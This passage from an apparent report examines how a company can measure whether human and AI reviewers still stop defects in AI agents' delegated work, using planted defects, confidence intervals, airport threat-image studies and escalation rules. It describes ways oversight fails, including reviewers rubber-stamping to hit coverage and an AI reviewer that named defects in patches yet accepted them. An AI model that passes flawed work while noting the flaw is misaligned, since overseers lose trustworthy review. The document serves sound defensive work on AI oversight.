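- The auditors finish preparing within the planned time in 90% of cases.
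- At least 90% of the meetings take place on time.

The targets for agreement may be too easy to meet. If two auditors each passed 95% of topics at random, without listening to the answers, they would still agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). The pilot should also report how far their agreement exceeds chance.

Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work very well or the audits were bad at detecting gaps. The auditors could partly check this by also questioning volunteers about work the volunteers had barely seen. If those volunteers passed too, the audits would not be measuring understanding well. Without a pause, the pilot also couldn't show whether a company would accept a failing grade that delayed an important release.

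*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes testing the person who decides whether to train or deploy an AI system. That person would write a statement claiming to understand the decision, the system and the argument that it is safe. They would then have to explain and challenge that argument, predict what would happen in new situations, list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but nobody has taken them yet.

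## How would one build a pair of indicators for delegated AI work?

An audit can show whether one team understands one piece of work. A company that accepts thousands of AI outputs also needs to know whether its reviewers as a group still stop enough defects. The pair of indicators below illustrates how it could find out. The numbers are invented, and none of the published schemes contains such a pair.

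### From a limit to a required level of review

Suppose that AI agents hand in *N* outputs a quarter, and a share *d* of them contain one serious defect each. People review a share *r* of the outputs (the review coverage) and find a share *c* of the defects in what they review (the catch rate). They therefore stop a share *r* × *c* of all the defects, and the rest escape:

escaped defects = *N* × *d* × (1 − *r* × *c*)

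If the company will accept an average of at most *T* escaped defects a quarter, its reviewers must achieve:

*r* × *c* ≥ 1 − *T* ÷ (*N* × *d*)

The KRI is *N* × *d*, the expected number of defects from agents. The KCI is *r* × *c*, the share of those defects that reviewers stop. As in Campos and colleagues' framework, the tolerance and either indicator together determine the threshold for the other.

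Let the agents produce 10,000 outputs a quarter, of which 0.5% are defective, and let the limit be ten escaped defects. Reviewers must then stop 40 of the 50 defects. They cover 95% of the outputs and catch 90% of the defects in them, so they meet the requirement. Then the company trebles the amount of work it delegates:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs a quarter | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Defects produced | 50 | 150 |
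| Required *r* × *c* | 0.80 | 0.933 |
| Actual *r* × *c* | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Escaped defects | About 7 | About 22 |

The company has broken its limit although no reviewer got worse. Its reviewers still cover 95% of the outputs, so they are doing three times as much work. With review of this quality, the company could have accepted at most about 13,800 outputs a quarter and stayed within its limit, and it could have calculated this before it added any agents.

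The example optimistically assumes that the catch rate stays at 90%. If output trebles but reviewing hours stay the same, each output gets a third of the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, tested how an AI reviewer's catch rate changes with effort. The reviewer checked drafts of figures from company accounts, and each lookup let it compare one line with the original statement. It caught every planted error with nine lookups, but only 48% with three and 32% with one. People may lose accuracy more slowly, but a company shouldn't assume that its reviewers' catch rate will hold when they have less time for each output.

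The limit applies to the average, so one quarter above it is only weak evidence that the average is too high. If an average of seven defects escape per quarter, the count will exceed ten in about one of every nine quarters by chance alone.

### Planting known defects

The company can count its outputs and reviews, but not the defects that reviewers miss. Asking an expert to recheck accepted work would be slow. With about seven defects left among 10,000 outputs, an expert who rechecked 500 of those outputs without error would have only a 30% chance of finding any.

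A quicker method is to plant defects. Someone outside the review team inserts known defects into a random selection of outputs, records them in a private register, and measures what share the reviewers catch. The release system must block every output on the register until someone has removed the defect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers software that AI systems build, defend and test, proposes this catch rate as an indicator of whether reviewers remain vigilant. It also proposes periodically measuring how many planted defects reviewers catch without help from AI.

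Planting defects also helps to estimate *d*. If reviewers find 43 real defects in a quarter and, judging by the planted ones, stop 85.5% of all defects, the agents produced about 50 (43 ÷ 0.855).

Airports have long tested their security staff in this way. Their X-ray systems occasionally add a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. A screener who spots the item presses a button, learns at once that the system had added it, and looks at the bag again without it. The system records each hit and miss.

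Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined four years of records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. They compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who were better at finding the projected items were also better at finding the real ones. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected items had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

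Scores on projected images therefore measure a real skill but overstate it. The screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who finds 90% of projected threats would find 90% of real ones. The scores are safer for comparing people, or for comparing one year with another.

Part of the reason may be where the images appear. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined 600 images from an airport. Some looked artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, and screeners found those threats more easily. But removing the odd angles would have lowered the detection rate by only about one percentage point, while leaving out the simplest bags lowered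 it by about ten. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. A company testing code review should likewise plant some of its defects in long, complicated changes.

### How many planted defects are enough?

Suppose the company plants 60 defects and reviewers catch 54. The estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%. At 95% coverage, about 5 to 12 real defects could then escape each quarter. The best estimate is within the limit of ten, but the true number could exceed it.

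To meet the limit at that coverage, reviewers need a catch rate of at least 84.2%. If they kept catching 90% of planted defects, the company would have to plant about 160, or roughly three for every one of the 50 real defects, before the bottom of the interval rose above 84.2%. The company could instead combine smaller tests from several quarters, but it would be slower to notice a decline in the catch rate.

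After the volume of work triples, the same coverage requires a catch rate of 98.2%. Reviewers would have to catch about 216 planted defects in a row to demonstrate that rate. Such a high rate is hard to verify as well as to achieve, which is a reason to limit the volume of work or prevent more defects before review.

Planting many defects may also change how people review. Research on visual search has found that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, and one purpose of projected threats is to make threats appear more often. That improves security, but it means the test partly produces the vigilance it measures. The company would have to keep planting defects to keep the benefit, and couldn't assume the catch rate applied to teams outside the scheme.

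### What counts as a catch?

A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted defect, so the company also needs to submit sound work and count how often reviewers reject it.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers made 65 defective changes and 69 sound ones to scientific code. Their automated checks, including an AI reviewer, stopped 64 of the 65 defects. The researchers then compared eight AI models as reviewers on the 47 defects that reached the AI review. The models caught 31 to 46 of these defects and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of the sound changes. The model that caught the most defects also raised the most false alarms. The researchers chose it anyway, which is reasonable if an error would do serious harm, but false alarms leave people less time for real defects.

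The reviewer must also reject the work for the right reason and act on what they find. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong software patches. At one setting, Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, although its reviews named the defect in 16 of them. Haiku may have treated the missing behaviour as something the issue did not require, but the defect would still have gone into the product.

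People can also see a problem without fixing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw AI agents on tasks with defects that produced no visible failure. In one task, they had to notice that the refund logic was wrong, correct it and check the correction. When participants saw evidence that revealed a defect, they resolved it in 27.8% of cases in one round and 51.4% in the next. In the formula above, a catch should therefore mean that the reviewer identified the planted defect and prevented the output from going ahead with it.

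### Are all defects equally serious?

The formula gives every defect the same weight, and an average catch rate can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose that 45 of the 50 defects would each waste a day's work, while the other five could corrupt the evidence that a model is safe. In the work they review, reviewers catch 95% of the time-wasting defects and 45% of the dangerous ones. Their overall catch rate is still 90%, and about seven defects still escape, but these include almost three of the five dangerous ones.

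The company should therefore set a separate limit for each level of severity and plant defects at each level. A limit can be below one escape a quarter. For example, a limit of 0.1 would allow one escape every two and a half years on average. Each level needs enough planted defects to give a useful estimate, so two or three levels are more practical than ten.

### Which outputs go unreviewed?

Multiplying *r* by *c* gives the right answer only if the unreviewed outputs are as likely to be defective as the rest. In the example, 500 of the 10,000 outputs go unreviewed, and at the average rate they contain 2.5 defects. If they are mostly routine corrections, they may contain almost none. But if they are large changes rushed through before a deadline, and 4% are defective, they contain 20 defects, which is twice the limit even if reviewers catch every defect in the other outputs.

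The company can allow for this by estimating the two defect rates separately:

escaped defects = *N* × [*r* × *d* among reviewed outputs × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *r*) × *d* among unreviewed outputs]

It would need to send a random sample of the normally unreviewed outputs to a careful reviewer.

The company could also plant defects before anyone decides which outputs to review. The share of these that reviewers stop would then estimate *r* × *c* directly. With the figures above, reviewers would stop about 51 of 60. This works only if the planted defects don't affect which outputs people choose to review, or affect the choice as real defects would.

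### Do defects come one at a time?

An agent that misunderstands an instruction may repeat the mistake in many outputs, and a reviewer who misses it once will probably miss it again. Suppose the 50 defects are five mistakes, each made ten times, and reviewers stop either every copy of a mistake or none. On average about seven defects still escape, but there is a 16% chance that 20 or more do, which would almost never happen if the defects were independent.

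The company can reduce this danger by searching for copies whenever someone finds a defect. It should also avoid making 60 planted defects from a few templates. Someone who recognises one version will recognise the others, so the test would provide much less information than one with 60 independent defects.

### Do planted defects resemble real ones?

If the planted defects are too easy to catch, the company will overestimate its catch rate and underestimate how many defects the agents produce. Both errors make the risk look lower than it is. Suppose again that reviewers find 43 real defects in a quarter and 90% of the planted ones. The company concludes that about seven real defects escaped. But its records would be the same if reviewers caught only 80% of real defects, in which case almost 14 escaped, or only 70%, in which case about 22 did.

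Planting defects that are hard enough to find takes several attempts. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. His early errors were so basic that the models found almost all of them. He then also deleted information, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main result. The best system found 71 of the final 100 errors. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely his errors match those in real papers.

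A company could base its planted defects on real ones that escaped its reviewers. This would still leave out defects that nobody has discovered, so the company should also plant omissions and ask experts in the work to invent other defects. It could then check the estimate against the defects found in use. If the formula predicts seven escapes a quarter and users keep reporting 15, the planted defects are probably too easy to catch.

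The collection also needs regular replacement. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners detected a growing share of projected threats over the four years, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The screeners may have become more skilled or may have learned the images, and the data could not distinguish between these explanations. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images once scores approach 90%.

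### Work that is too hard to judge

A person has to know what a correct argument would look like to plant a convincing defect in it, so nobody can do this with an argument that nobody can judge. A reviewer may still approve such work, and the approval would count towards coverage.

The cautious solution is to assume a catch rate of zero for this work. If agents produce 200 such outputs a quarter and the company assumes 5% are defective, it should expect ten escaped defects, which would use up the entire limit. The company would then have to accept less of this work or find a way to make it checkable.

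A company could bring in a specialist or ask for a proof that a computer can check. A comprehension audit could also show whether the team understands what it has accepted. A clearer display may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company should therefore test such a tool by planting defects in checkable work before assuming that it raises the catch rate.

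Lack of time can also make work impossible to judge. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that people review a decision only if they have at least as much time as a competent reviewer needs. Otherwise, the company should set limits in advance on what the AI may do without approval. This is more honest than asking someone to approve a decision they don't have time to judge.

### AI reviewers that share the author's blind spots

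The company might add an AI reviewer to help check the 30,000 outputs. People currently miss about 22 of the 150 defects. Suppose the AI reviewer reads every output and catches 60% of planted defects. If it also catches 60% of the defects that people miss, about nine will escape, and the company will be back within its limit. If it catches only 30% of those, about 15 will escape. The AI reviewer's score on planted defects would be 60% in both cases, so the company has to test people and the AI on the same planted defects and count how many both miss.

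Even this test may overstate how well the AI reviewer catches defects. The defects a person plants may be ones the AI author would never make, and the mistakes it does make may look correct to a reviewer based on the same model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two AI systems from the same family are likely to have the same blind spots. If their errors are closely correlated, the two together will miss nearly as much as one would alone.

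Using a different developer's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Models tended to overrate less accurate models when judging them, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. These were older models answering exam questions, so the figures may not apply to current models reviewing code.

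Some evidence also suggests that using different models helps. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, while the general-purpose models together found 91, compared with 71 for the best one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in AI-written code, tutorials and scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. The evidence is also fairly weak because Song could not verify the origin of some same-model records.

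*The Specification as Quality Gate* recommends giving the AI reviewer an independent specification of what the code should do. Without one, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. The specification could still be wrong, and people would have to write it or at least understand it. The company should also test the AI reviewer on mistakes the AI author actually made, and set a separate minimum score for the people, since a good combined score could hide a decline in their performance.

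People who see the AI reviewer's verdict first may agree with it by default. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The company could then measure what people catch on their own and how often they disagree with the AI.

### Reviewers who work to the metric

If managers reward coverage, reviewers can raise it to 100% by approving work they have barely read. Reviewers have less reason to do this if managers instead reward coverage multiplied by the catch rate, which gives the share of defects stopped. If coverage rises from 95% to 100% but the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, that share falls from 85.5% to 80%.

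Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted defects, or warn one another about them. Airports have had this problem with covert tests of their screeners. *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), a report by the US federal auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes tests organised by local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). At several airports, the staff struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse at most of them, so the earlier results had probably overstated their performance.

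A company should therefore have outsiders, or at least a separate team, plant the defects and vary when they appear. It can also compare each reviewer's rejections with the known defect rate, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes. If 0.5% of outputs are defective, a reviewer who catches 90% of defects should find four or five in 1,000 outputs and has only about a 1% chance of finding none.

Tying pay to individual scores would be unwise. If ten reviewers share 60 planted defects, each sees six, and one lucky guess changes a reviewer's score by 17 percentage points. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener were enough for a rough comparison when the images were challenging. For decisions with consequences for an individual, they recommend a higher standard, which required 159 to 324 images. A code reviewer will rarely see that many planted defects in half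 a year. The results are better for judging whether the whole team has enough time, tools and expertise.

### Who sets the limit?

The limit of ten has no scientific basis. Setting it requires someone to judge how much harm an escaped defect could do and how much of that harm is acceptable. For delegated work inside a company, the board could approve the limit on the advice of the chief risk officer. Neither the manager who benefits from faster delegation nor the head of the review team should set it.

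They must also choose between limiting the number of escaped defects and limiting the rate. A limit of one escape per 1,000 outputs allows ten escapes in a quarter when agents produce 10,000 outputs, and 30 when they produce 30,000. The company could therefore triple the work it delegates, let 22 defects escape and stay within the limit. A rate is useful for comparing teams of different sizes. But if each escaped defect can do the same damage, a fixed number protects better because it limits the total harm.

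### Who checks the readings?

The people who plant the defects should keep the register and calculate the results without going through the managers whose teams they test. An internal or external auditor can then check the register against the review records and repeat part of the test. The TSA's experience shows why repeating the test matters. Some airports had much higher detection rates than others on the same tests, which made officials suspicious, and the contractor's results later seemed to confirm their concerns.

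The auditor should also look for missing results. GAO found that almost 14% of airports had reported no projected-image data in 2013, partly because the software was incompatible with new X-ray machines. The TSA used the incomplete data to decide which images to replace. GAO recommended collecting the missing results and later marked the recommendation as implemented. In a company, the teams that submit no results may be the ones under the most pressure, so an average of the other teams' results could be misleading. The company should treat a missing result as a failure to show that review is adequate.

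### What happens at a breach?

The company should agree on its responses before it sees the results. The following rules would suit the example:

| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| The whole confidence interval for *r* × *c* meets the requirement | Continue |
| The best estimate meets it, but the bottom of the interval does not | Delegate no more work than now, and plant more defects |
| The best estimate misses it | Slow delegation or add review within two weeks |
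| The estimate still misses it after two weeks, or there is no valid reading | Stop delegating that kind of work |

With 54 of 60 planted defects caught, the company is already in the second row, so it would not be allowed to triple the work. If it did so anyway, it would move to the third row.

Slowing delegation is the simplest response. The company could immediately cut its agents' output from 30,000 to about 13,800 a quarter, or somewhat less to allow for uncertainty, but it would give up more than half of the extra speed it wanted.

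If the company added enough reviewers to keep coverage at 95%, 22 defects would still escape. To bring that number within the limit, a second person would have to read every output and catch at least 54% of the defects that would otherwise escape. The company would then need about six times as many reviews as it did before the work tripled. It could reserve the second review for work in which a defect would be most serious, if the limits for each level of severity allow that.

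The company could also reduce the defects that reach reviewers. If better tests and clearer instructions cut the defect rate from 0.5% to 0.23%, the existing quality of review would be enough for 30,000 outputs. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of a large software company that included a survey of 2,590 people, supports combining these measures. Developers there found it most useful when the company gave review more resources, moved some checking earlier, and directed reviewers' attention to what mattered most. These are opinions rather than measured catch rates, so a company should test whether the same measures help its own reviewers.

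If neither slower delegation nor more review brings the estimate back within the limit, the company should stop, though it may not have to halt all development, which the framework of Campos and colleagues would require. It can often begin by withdrawing agents from the kind of work that failed while people continue it. If the failure concerns evidence that a new model is safe, the company should also hold back the model, because the people deciding whether to release it may be relying on defective evidence.

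One named executive should have the authority to order these steps, and a deadline should force the decision if that person does nothing. In 2015, the TSA created a process for resolving weaknesses across the agency. Its inspectors submitted nine weaknesses they had found through covert tests, but the process had formally resolved none of them by September 2018, according to a Defense Daily report on a later GAO review. Before restarting the work, the company should have to run a new round of planted defects, and someone other than the executive who wants to resume should check the result.
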